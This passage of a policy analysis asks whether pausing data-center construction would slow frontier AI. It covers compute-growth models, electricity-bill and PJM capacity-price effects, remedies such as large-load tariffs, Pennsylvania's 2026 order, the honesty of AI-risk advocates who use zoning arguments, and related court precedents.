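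- **Ability depends on compute and methods.** The time horizon is a function of training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of methods, A.
- **Methods depend on experiments.** A improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E, but new ideas may get harder to find as A rises. The equation is dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ describes how much extra experiments help.
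- **Both then grow with compute.** In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E and C grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

In this model, a halt delays methods as well as chips, so a 12-month delay in compute eventually delays what AI can do by about 12 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. After each model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

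They also used OpenAI's spending forecasts to project what would happen if compute growth slowed after about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend implies. Later milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

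The model assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit the search for better methods. It would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves and find those methods without much more compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and more work on methods to make up part of the loss.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. At a T of 9 months, a tenfold gap in compute should produce a lag of about 30 months, but Chinese models generally trail the best American ones by much less. Compute therefore seems to matter less than the simple formula implies. However, Chinese developers can copy methods that others have already found and train on the answers of stronger models, which a developer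 at the frontier can't do.

### OpenAI's and Google's evidence

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published new evidence on this question in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

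*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Models can improve a great deal without better pretraining, as they did during the slow period. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

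Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Even though its pretraining had stalled, OpenAI had 17 times as much compute for experiments, reasoning and serving users, so its progress over that period isn't evidence that AI can advance without more compute.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how fast models improve when the quality of their pretraining stays the same. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, those with equally good pretraining improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on pretraining alone would at most halve the pace of progress. A construction halt would limit the compute for every stage of training, so it could slow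 progress by more than half.

The reason OpenAI's loss began to fall so fast in 2026 is less clear. If AI-designed methods are responsible, future progress may depend less on new data centers. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. But the cause may be more ordinary. Gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and compute at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sharp bend in the loss curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

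Broader measures of AI's abilities do not show the same sudden change. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold acceleration in predicting OpenAI's code does not mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

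In October 2026, Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment, and reported no significant speedup from AI doing its research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both accounts could be true, since AI agents that run experiments also need compute.

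*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with forecasts based on METR's benchmark. The tasks AI was forecast to complete reliably were 33 times as long as those it actually completed reliably at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. If Naam is right, AI is further from replacing human researchers than the benchmarks suggest, and the companies cannot yet rely on it to make up for a shortage of compute.

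On this evidence, a year-long halt in new compute would probably delay frontier AI by between two months (the most optimistic case for developers) and a year. Half a year is a reasonable guess if labs find few new sources of compute, but it would be too high if AI soon does most of the work of finding new methods.

### Would AI catch up when building resumed?

Critics of a pause expect compute to jump when the pause ends. Suppose that after a one-year pause, companies needed only six months to install all the compute they had planned for the 18 months. Compute would grow almost fourfold in those six months, compared with about 1.6-fold in a normal six months. Developers would be back on their original schedule, but would have had less time to study each new model while catching up.

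A jump that large is unlikely to come from stockpiled chips. Chips for the 38 GW of data centers expected to open in the United States in 2027 would cost more than $1 trillion, about as much as the world now spends on AI chips and data centers in a year. Few companies could afford to store them unused, especially since newer chips offer about 30 percent more computing for the money each year. Chipmakers would probably cut production or look for foreign buyers.

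Half-built campuses are a more realistic source. More than 24 GW of capacity worldwide was in an advanced stage of construction in October 2026, and companies could finish the American part soon after a halt ended. Most other projects would need a year or more of building, or somewhat less if their power supply was ready.

Better methods are easier to stockpile, because a lab can keep them on file until it has the compute to use them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a similar problem with limits on pretraining loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, is concerned that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

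Some of those methods need little compute to develop. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Researchers could keep collecting and filtering data during a halt, though the largest labs use a lot of compute for this.

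If gw's explanation of OpenAI's fast progress in 2026 is right, two years of pretraining research paid off within a few months, which is a real example of catching up. But OpenAI's total compute was growing very quickly during those years, so its researchers could run far more experiments than they could during a construction halt. After a halt, they would probably have fewer research results to apply.

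Researchers would also find it hard to test some methods without new compute. Many improvements help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones, according to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). During a halt, a lab might overlook or underestimate such a method. This would slow progress during the halt, but it could make the jump afterwards larger and harder to predict, because the method would suddenly become much more useful when the lab got more chips.

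Congress could reduce the jump by limiting how much new capacity opened each year after a halt, but the Sanders bill does not require this. Without such a limit, most of the extra time would come before construction resumed, when researchers could study only the models that existing data centers could train. The most capable models would still arrive in quick succession afterward.

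## Can objections about bills and climate be met while AI grows?

AI companies could satisfy many opponents of data centers without slowing AI, because they can easily pay for grid upgrades, household bills and better cooling. New power plants are harder because they take years to build, however much a company pays. AI-risk advocates would therefore lose allies who object to bills or cooling much sooner than allies whose objections can only be met by building new power plants.

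### How a data center changes household bills

Power lines, substations and power plants cost a utility about the same whether it sells a little electricity or a lot. A new data center can lower everyone's rates by sharing those costs, or raise rates by forcing the utility to build more.

Suppose that each year a utility has $1 billion in fixed costs and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh). It has to collect 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs, so a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,000 toward them. Then a 230 MW data center opens and buys 2 TWh a year.

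| Case | Costs to share | Sales sharing them | Household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | $1,000 |
| The grid has room, and new costs are $100 million | $1.1 billion | 12 TWh | $917 |
| The utility must build, and new costs are $400 million | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | $1,167 |
| The same, but the data center pays the $400 million | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | $1,000 |
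| The data center closes early and leaves the $400 million unpaid | $1.4 billion | 10 TWh | $1,400 |

The household pays less if the new costs are below $200 million a year, the amount the data center would pay at the old rate.

Until recently, states where electricity demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review that Google's charity helped fund, reports this pattern for 2019 to 2024. Utilities were mostly replacing old equipment, and more sales helped pay for it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a similar pattern everywhere except in the PJM region, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a paper by the consultancy E3. But developers prefer states with cheap power, which could produce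 part of this pattern even if data centers lowered nobody's rates.

Local studies are less favorable. E3 cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found retail rates rose slightly on average after the first data center arrived in some US counties. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found wholesale prices up to 20 percent higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away.

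In 2025, residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. The Columbia review attributes the increase to several causes, including storms, gas prices and aging equipment. In California, wildfire costs make up about 17 percent of the revenue utilities need to collect. Households can't separate these causes on a bill, so many would probably keep blaming data centers even if AI companies paid every cost they caused.

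### Capacity prices in the PJM region

PJM pays power plants to promise to be available when demand is highest. It sets the price of this capacity in an auction, and customers pay for it through their bills. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 the next year and $325 in the July 2026 auction, according to *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026). A household that uses 3 kilowatts at peak times would go from paying about $32 a year for capacity to about $356, unless its utility owns plants or has long contracts at lower prices. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose 17 to 20 percent in 2025.

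PJM's July capacity auction cost $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of that to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The monitor also attributes nearly half the total cost of the last four auctions to them.

Every power plant in PJM's capacity auction receives the same price, set by the most expensive offer PJM has to accept. Extra demand raises that price for everyone, so a data center can raise its neighbors' bills even if it pays for all its own capacity.

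PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, including demand from many data centers that don't exist yet. According to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026), state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November to postpone its December auction until it had cut data centers from the forecast. They warned that consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

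*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) blames PJM more than data centers. The researchers rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in the original cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations could be right, since prices in a badly designed auction can rise sharply after a modest increase in demand.

Capacity is also only part of the cost of power. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that PJM's total wholesale costs rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and that data-center load made up 9 percent of the total. The data-center share was about $5 billion and the increase was about $18 billion, so most of the increase must have had other causes.

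The July auction will keep bills high through May 2029, according to the environmental group NRDC's *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*. Even if AI companies agreed now to pay all their future costs, households in the region could stay angry for two more years. AI-risk advocates therefore have longer to work with these households as allies than the companies' promises suggest.

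### Making data centers pay

A large-load tariff sets utility terms that make very large electricity users pay the grid costs they cause. SEPA, an organization that tracks the power industry, counted 104 approved or proposed tariffs and service rules of this kind in 37 states by the end of June 2026. Utility Dive reported that state regulators approved 29 such tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years.

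Most of these tariffs require collateral and set a minimum contract length and a minimum bill, according to Utility Dive's report on a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group. These terms guard against the last case in the table.

Once regulators approve a tariff, companies are bound by it, but experts told Utility Dive that it is too soon to know whether these tariffs work. Utilities profit from what they build, so they have a reason to build a lot and spread the cost. Rivera Rivota and colleagues describe an accusation in one report that utilities classify new lines for data centers as general reliability upgrades, which all customers pay for. Some data centers have confidential contracts, so consumer advocates can't check whether those data centers pay enough. Another analysis in Rivera Rivota and colleagues' review found that customers in seven PJM states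 paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centers.

A strict tariff would hardly slow an AI company. In the example above, the data center pays about $233 million if everyone shares the new costs and $400 million if it pays for them alone. By SemiAnalysis's estimate of AI revenue, a data center of that size brings in roughly $2.5 billion a year, so the extra $167 million is about 7 percent of revenue.

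Seven of the largest AI companies have also signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits them to supply their own new power and pay for all the grid upgrades they need. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) notes that the pledge is not binding. Brookings wants governments to replace such voluntary promises with enforceable rules.

Some developers now offer credits on household bills, according to Barkin and colleagues. They link to AirTrunk's proposal for a A$3.7 billion data center in New South Wales, Australia, which includes a A$37 million community offer, or 1 percent of the price. A gigawatt campus could give 100,000 households $500 each per year for a total of $50 million, about half a percent of its annual revenue. Credits may also win more support than tariffs, because people can see a $500 credit but don't notice when a tariff works and their bill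 stays the same.

A credit does not add power plants, though, and PJM is short of them. Its July auction secured 6,831 MW less than PJM needs to meet its usual reliability standard. PJM's market monitor wants new data centers to bring their own new generation. According to the American Public Power Association, that would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain data-center forecasts on other customers, although existing data centers would still affect prices.

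This rule could slow AI considerably. Only 525 MW of new generation, including upgrades to existing plants, cleared the July auction, about half of what a one-gigawatt campus needs. Developers can also contract privately for new plants or build their own, but they would face the same turbine shortage. AI-risk advocates and ratepayers therefore both have good reason to want the rule.

PJM has proposed a one-time auction to buy new supply, and Pennsylvania wants data centers to pay for that supply. FERC accepted the auction and then froze it for five months. PJM's revised plan opens bidding on March 1, 2027, and announces the winners on May 10 (Marcellus Drilling News, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*, 2026). PJM acknowledged that the plan's success depends on states protecting households from the costs (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to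 meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

### Clean power

An AI company could answer climate campaigners by adding as much clean electricity as it uses. A gigawatt campus running all year would need roughly 4 GW of solar panels, because panels average about a quarter of their maximum output. It would also need batteries or another source of power at night. A rich company can pay for this, but it still needs land, grid connections and local permits for the panels.

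Governments have asked for much less. Meyer (2026) reports in *What Shapiro’s new data center order does — and doesn’t* that Pennsylvania's standards require a data center to get 10 percent of its energy from clean sources in the state at first, and 32 percent by 2035. If efficient gas plants supplied the other 68 percent, a gigawatt campus would still cause about 2.4 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year. A climate group that opposes new gas plants would have little reason to drop its objection.

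Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite studies suggesting that utilities could also meet about 260 GW of growth in demand through more efficient buildings, better power lines, the grid connections of closed plants, and programs that coordinate home batteries and appliances. These measures would reduce the need for new gas plants, but they would also allow more AI growth.

### Cutting back for a few hours

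Utilities build enough power plants to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. A data center that cuts its power use during those peak hours adds much less to the need for new plants.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the existing American grid could take 76 GW of new load if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they could otherwise use in a year. The average cutback would last less than two hours. The 76 GW is twice the data-center capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027.

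A gigawatt AI campus that gave up 0.25 percent of its output would lose about $25 million to $30 million a year in revenue. Its owner would gladly accept that loss to connect to the grid a few months earlier. An AI-risk advocate who campaigns about grid strain could therefore help bring about a solution that speeds up AI.

The Duke estimate considers whether there are enough power plants, but not whether local lines can carry the electricity. Cutbacks are also easier for training runs, which a developer can pause and resume later, than for serving users, who expect answers at once. Data centers may switch to diesel generators during a cutback, which pollutes the air nearby. Even without diesel, the extra load would make existing gas plants run more during the rest of the year, so flexible use does not solve the climate problem.

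### Cooling with less water

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water. Others move heat from the chips through a closed loop of liquid and release it into the air with large fans. These need little new water because the loop reuses its liquid, but their fans and chillers use more electricity, especially in hot weather. If the cooling equipment took an extra 5 percent of a 1 GW campus's power, the chips would have 50 MW less.

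Water is probably the easiest complaint to settle, except in very dry places or where the power plants serving a data center also need a lot of it. Barkin and colleagues expect many developers to be able to meet a requirement for thorough water studies, depending on the cooling design and the local supply. Starting in July 2027, Pennsylvania will require operating data centers to report their water use every year, by month and source.

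### Which remedies are binding

| Remedy | Is it binding? | Has it worked? | Would it slow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariffs | Yes, once regulators approve them | Too early to know | Hardly |
| Company pledge to pay full costs | No | Too early to know | Only if it makes companies wait for new plants |
| Credits on household bills | Only under a contract or permit | Little evidence yet | No |
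| PJM's cap on capacity prices | Yes | Yes for bills, no for supply | No |
| New generation for each data center | Under Pennsylvania's terms, for developers who sign | Too early to know | Yes, while new plants are scarce |
| Cutbacks at peak times | In Texas, for users above 75 MW; FERC rejected most of PJM's plan | Little evidence yet | No, it could speed AI up |
| Closed-loop cooling | Where a permit requires it | Yes, it saves water | Slightly |

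The price cap has the clearest result. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania negotiated it, and his administration says it has saved consumers more than $30 billion. Without it, the price in one recent auction would have reached nearly $530 per megawatt per day, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. But a cap only limits what customers pay for scarce capacity, and PJM's last two auctions ended in a shortage.

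### Objections that money does not settle

Developers can pay for quieter fans, sound walls and greater distance from homes, but a neighbor who hears turbines at night may still want them gone. Money does even less for someone who wants a field left undeveloped. The usual solution is to build elsewhere. Meyer reports that Sam Robinson, one of Shapiro's deputy chiefs of staff, said some parts of Pennsylvania have one house per square mile and that nobody there would care about a data center.

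Distrust makes every other complaint harder to settle, because people won't accept promises about water or bills from a company they don't believe. Brookings notes that estimates of data centers' effects vary widely because researchers can't see the companies' own figures. In Memphis, a community group began taking its own measurements of pollution from data centers. Amazon's cloud business and Google have started to drop nondisclosure agreements, according to Barkin and colleagues. More openness could win trust, but it could also give opponents better evidence.

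Some opponents dislike AI itself, because they expect it to take jobs or give technology companies too much power. A developer can satisfy them only by not building. They are the most reliable allies for AI-risk advocates, but few data-center opponents object mainly to AI.

### Pennsylvania's conditions and the split over a pause

In the November 2026 governor's races in ten major data-center states, nine of the 20 nominees wanted a pause and eleven wanted conditions. Either policy might satisfy a voter worried about bills, but an AI-risk advocate needs the pause.

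Shapiro chose conditions. On August 18, 2026, he signed an order covering data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. It offers developers a choice:

- **Developers who sign an agreement** accept the state's standards on power, jobs, public meetings and the environment. The state then issues each permit as soon as its paperwork is ready.
- **Developers who refuse** must submit every permit application before the state will issue any of them. They also need any water approvals before the environmental regulator starts its review.

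Both groups need local approval before they can get state permits. Previously, a developer could get a state permit and start moving earth before the town had voted, which pressured local officials to agree. The new rule will effectively halt projects that local officials oppose, according to *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (Aton and Marshall, 2026).

A developer who refuses the state's terms can still build, but would lose an exemption from the 6 percent sales tax. If a gigawatt campus costs $40 billion and four fifths of that is for computing equipment, the exemption saves its owner about $1.9 billion. Such a campus can easily meet most of the standards, such as investing at least $250 million and creating at least 50 well-paid permanent jobs. Shapiro says the companies "can afford to be good neighbors" (Crimmins, 2026, *Data center moratoriums are sweeping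 the nation*).

The power requirement could be more difficult. Meyer summarizes it as requiring developers to "build, buy, or bring online" the capacity they need. If buying from an existing plant counts, a developer can comply by signing a contract, leaving the region as short of power as before. If the state requires new plants, the rule could delay large campuses for years.

Other parts of the order are requests that the state's utility commission can refuse. Shapiro's administration will urge the commission to make data centers pay for PJM's special auction and to cut their power before anyone else's in an emergency, unless they have secured new capacity for all their demand.

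The Pennsylvania governor's order divided people who had shared complaints about data centers. Sean McGarvey, president of the building trades' umbrella organization, said that communities need environmental safeguards, affordable energy and construction careers, and that "we do not have to choose among them", according to the Governor's Office. The clean-energy group Vote Solar also welcomed the order but said critical work remained, according to the office's *What They Are Saying*. The governor's staff chose these statements and left out his critics. Grassroots campaigners and Stacy Garrity, his Republican opponent, complained that he had not limited data centers. Garrity wanted a temporary moratorium.

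Opponents in other states could divide the same way. Construction unions and some clean-energy groups may accept conditions on data centers early, and many ratepayers may follow once their bills stop rising. Groups that formed to stop a particular data center will probably hold out longer, as will national campaigners like Food & Water Watch, which has already rejected a federal bill to protect ratepayers. These groups can still win local votes but may find it harder to pass a statewide pause without ratepayers' support.

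Shapiro's order may also calm people without stopping much construction. Developers had reportedly proposed more than 100 data centers in Pennsylvania, but the state's environmental regulator had received permit applications for only 20, and five had the permits they needed. Shapiro said most of the proposals would never be built and were "scaring our communities". If the new rules discourage those proposals, fewer towns will have a reason to organize, while the serious projects go ahead.

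## Is it honest and lawful to fight AI risk through environmental and zoning arguments?

An AI-risk advocate can honestly oppose a data center over utility bills or water use, as long as they believe the argument. Judges also care less about motives than campaigners might expect. A town needs an ordinary land-use reason to refuse a building, but no federal law currently stops a state from also citing fears about AI.

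### Three speakers at a county hearing

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Helen each ask a county board to pause data-center construction, and all think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Ruth has studied the utility's plans and thinks a proposed campus will raise her neighbors' bills, so she talks about that and leaves out AI. Tom knows the campus would use closed-loop cooling and very little water, but he warns the board about the aquifer because the audience cares about it. Helen says she came because of AI, she has no strong view about water, and she supports the pause her neighbors want.

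Ruth has told no lies. Voters rarely list all their reasons, and the board can check what she says about bills without knowing her other reasons. The philosopher Robert Audi proposed a stricter test for religious citizens. He thought they should support a coercive law only if they also have a secular reason strong enough to move them by itself. A similar test works for fear of AI. Ruth passes if she would still want the pause had she never heard of AI risk.

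Her silence becomes a problem when people start to bargain. If the developer offers to pay every grid cost and Ruth objects to noise instead, and then to traffic, the developer and any neighbors who wanted the deal have wasted their time on someone who was never going to agree. Once she negotiates on her neighbors' behalf, she should tell them that lower bills won't satisfy her. She should also double-check her evidence about bills, because she would like it to be true.

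Tom deceives the board, and he would still deceive it if he said only that some campuses use a lot of water, which is true, and let people assume this one would too. Honesty also depends on what a speaker knows. Food & Water Watch's first letter to Congress largely blamed data centers for rising electricity rates, while the Columbia University review found several causes. A campaigner who has seen only the letter can repeat its claim in good faith, but would be dishonest to keep repeating it after reading and believing the review.

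Micah Schwartzman, a legal scholar, argues in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011) that people should offer only the public justifications they believe, partly because debate corrects mistakes only when they do. If an engineer showed the board that the aquifer was safe, Tom would still oppose the data center, because he never believed the aquifer was at risk. The board might also use up its bargaining power on cooling equipment, which would not reduce the danger Tom fears.

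That lawyers argue for things they doubt is a weak defense for Tom. Everyone in a courtroom knows what a lawyer's job is, and another lawyer argues back, whereas the board thinks Tom is a resident who is worried about his well.

An advocate can honestly argue from beliefs that the listeners hold and the advocate may not, as long as the advocate is open about doing so. The philosopher John Rawls calls this conjecture in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). An advocate who didn't care about electricity prices could say, "I'm here because of AI, but if you care about your bills, look at what the utility plans to build." The advocate would still have to believe that the plan would raise bills. Tom can't do this with water, because he thinks the claim about water is false as well as unimportant.

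Helen deceives nobody. She and her neighbors want the same pause for different reasons, which is common in politics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such deals incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on why it is right. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, who write on public justification, go further, arguing that a law can be justified to everyone even if no single reason for it is. Helen should still tell her allies what would end her support, because they may expect the campaign to stop when the developer agrees to their terms, and she doesn't expect that.

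The Sanders bill takes Helen's approach, because a supporter who cares only about utility bills can learn the sponsors' goals from the bill's findings.

AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a toolkit for local governments, is harder to judge. It advises towns that cannot ban data centers outright to reject applications that conflict with their plans for water, energy, heat, public health or equity. It also suggests conditional use permits, which a town can revoke if the operator breaks the terms. The toolkit urges towns to protect residents from the harms of AI, a technology it calls largely unproven, so readers know that the institute objects to AI as well as to the buildings. Without that statement, the advice might look like a list of excuses. A town would be acting like Tom only if it cited its plans to reject a data center that it believed complied with all of them.

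### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave coalitions of this kind their best-known name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Laws that close liquor stores on Sundays please Baptists, who object to drinking and argue publicly for the laws, and bootleggers, who profit from selling without competition. Yandle thought regulation lasts longest when it has both kinds of support.

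Critics could call AI-risk advocates the bootleggers, since neighbors make the public case and the advocates get the delay they want. But bootleggers want profit, whereas the advocates think they are protecting the neighbors too. Companies that already own large data centers are more like bootleggers, because a pause would keep out competitors.

Yandle's story is most useful as a warning about the details of regulation. In the 1970s, American environmentalists wanted less sulfur in the air, and eastern coal companies wanted to keep selling high-sulfur coal. The resulting federal rules protected the eastern companies by making new power plants install expensive scrubbers even if they burned cleaner western coal. A data-center pause could similarly protect the owners of existing data centers, who might support it in return for the right to replace old chips with new ones. Under that deal, frontier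 training would continue, newcomers would be kept out, and AI-risk advocates would have provided the moral argument for the pause.

### Does the size of the risk excuse a lie?

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might defend Tom by arguing that a misleading sentence about an aquifer is trivial compared with the lives that delaying AI could save. If holding back 2.3 GW of data centers delays frontier AI by two weeks, holding back 100 MW delays it by about 15 hours. If a full year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, 15 hours would save nearly 140,000 lives on average, in a world of 8 billion people.

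The same arithmetic applies to the harm from getting caught. Suppose a scandal over false claims made Congress one percentage point less likely to pass a strong AI law, and that law would have lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The scandal would cause 800,000 deaths on average, so a lie with more than about a one-in-six chance of causing it would do more harm than good. One resident's lie would rarely affect Congress that much, but a leaked memo from a national group telling its members to exaggerate about water might.

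Tom's lie also accounts for the 15 hours only if it changes the vote. In most places the neighbors already oppose the data center and are making the water argument themselves, many of them sincerely. One more person making it adds little, so Tom would give up almost nothing by being honest.

AI-risk advocates have more to lose from a reputation for dishonesty than most campaigners do. People can't check a forecast of extinction the way they can check a claim about noise by standing near a data center, so they have to trust partly in the forecasters' judgment and honesty. Masley protects that trust by refusing to repeat misleading claims about data centers, whether or not those claims would provoke a political backlash.

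Other people could use Tom's excuse. Someone who thinks faster AI will cure cancer could claim that data centers use no water, as the commerce secretary did, and feel justified by the lives at stake. An official who thinks losing to China would be a catastrophe could do the same. If everyone with a frightening enough forecast felt free to lie, the public would have no good way to tell which forecast was right.

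Some philosophers who normally forbid lying allow it to prevent a disaster, as when a murderer asks where a victim is hiding. A county hearing differs from that case, in which the danger is immediate and certain and lying is the only way to stop it.

### Should a town settle a global question?

A small community like Howell Township has authority over its own land, but it has no special claim to decide how fast the world develops AI. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that, in principle, everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it. The dangers and medical benefits of AI could reach everyone on Earth, so a township vote falls far short of that standard, as do a vote in Congress and an AI company's decision to train a larger model.

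A township that refuses a data center does not stop anyone else from hosting it. Its refusal resembles a worker's decision not to build weapons more than a government's decision to ban them. This comparison weakens if hundreds of towns refuse, because together they might set national policy without a national debate. Only residents near good sites would have had a vote, which leaves out people in cities with no room for a data center and patients who might benefit from AI. Zoning also has a poor record of serving outsiders, since homeowners have long used it to keep out apartments and the people who would live in them.

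A critic of moratoria, writing in Jacobin, calls blocking construction a "tempting shortcut" and says the real challenge is to build democratic oversight of AI. But Congress has not built that oversight, and in the meantime most people have no say in how AI develops. A temporary pause that residents adopt in an open vote seems fairer, because they can reverse it if they were wrong, although a reversal would come too late for patients who died waiting for a cure. The argument is weaker for a permanent ban, and weaker still when officials hide their reasons, because residents can't hold a council to account for a decision about AI if they think it was about water.

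### Zoning powers and pretext

States give towns and counties the power to zone for public health, safety and general welfare. Since *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* in 1926, judges have generally upheld zoning rules unless they are clearly arbitrary and have no real connection to those aims.

When a council passes a general rule such as a moratorium, judges usually ask only whether a legitimate reason could support it. Few would investigate whether that reason was a pretext for a council member's private fear of AI. But when a board decides one company's application for a special use permit, it acts more like a judge and has to apply the criteria in its code to the evidence. Those criteria typically include traffic, noise and the character of the area, so a refusal based on fear of superintelligence would be easy to overturn. Helen can safely give her speech at a hearing on a moratorium, but if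 board members repeated it at a permit hearing, they might help the developer's lawyers.

Congress can bar local governments from rejecting a project for a particular reason. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a town cannot refuse a cell tower because residents fear its radio waves, as long as the tower meets federal emission limits. Residents who fear the waves therefore have an incentive to cite views and property values instead, and some judges have rejected concerns about property values as disguised objections to radio waves.

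Judges can be stricter with government agencies than with legislatures. In June 2019, the Supreme Court refused to let the Commerce Department add a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, seemed contrived. A federal agency that cited wetlands to hold up a gas pipeline, when its leaders really wanted to slow AI, would risk the same result.

### California's nuclear moratorium

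The closest precedent for a state blocking construction of a feared technology is *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1983. In 1976, California had barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their waste permanently. Utilities sued, arguing that Congress had left nuclear safety to the federal government.

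The Court agreed that a state could not impose a moratorium on nuclear plants for safety reasons. But Congress had left states to decide whether they needed a new power plant, what kind to build, where to put it and what customers should pay. California said its concern was economic, because plants with nowhere to send their used fuel might face unpredictable costs or have to shut down. The Court accepted that reason and upheld the moratorium.

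The utilities had grounds for suspicion. The law did not require anyone to consider what waste disposal would cost. Legislators had also written it as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that proposed a similar ban and cited the threat of harm to California's land and people. Voters rejected that measure. The Court replied that the history of other measures did not "taint" this one. It declined to investigate further because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and because California could have stopped the plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds. Congress could take that power away if states were misusing it.

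The utilities could sue before California refused a plant, because planning one took 12 to 14 years and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before it filed its first notice. AI developers who have spent heavily on a site could make the same argument for an early ruling on a moratorium.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have let a state refuse nuclear plants even if its reason was fear of a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged whether plants were safe, but it did not compare their dangers with those of other power sources. Blackmun warned that if states could not make that comparison either, only the utility that wanted to build the plant would decide. That concern is stronger for AI because no federal agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors.

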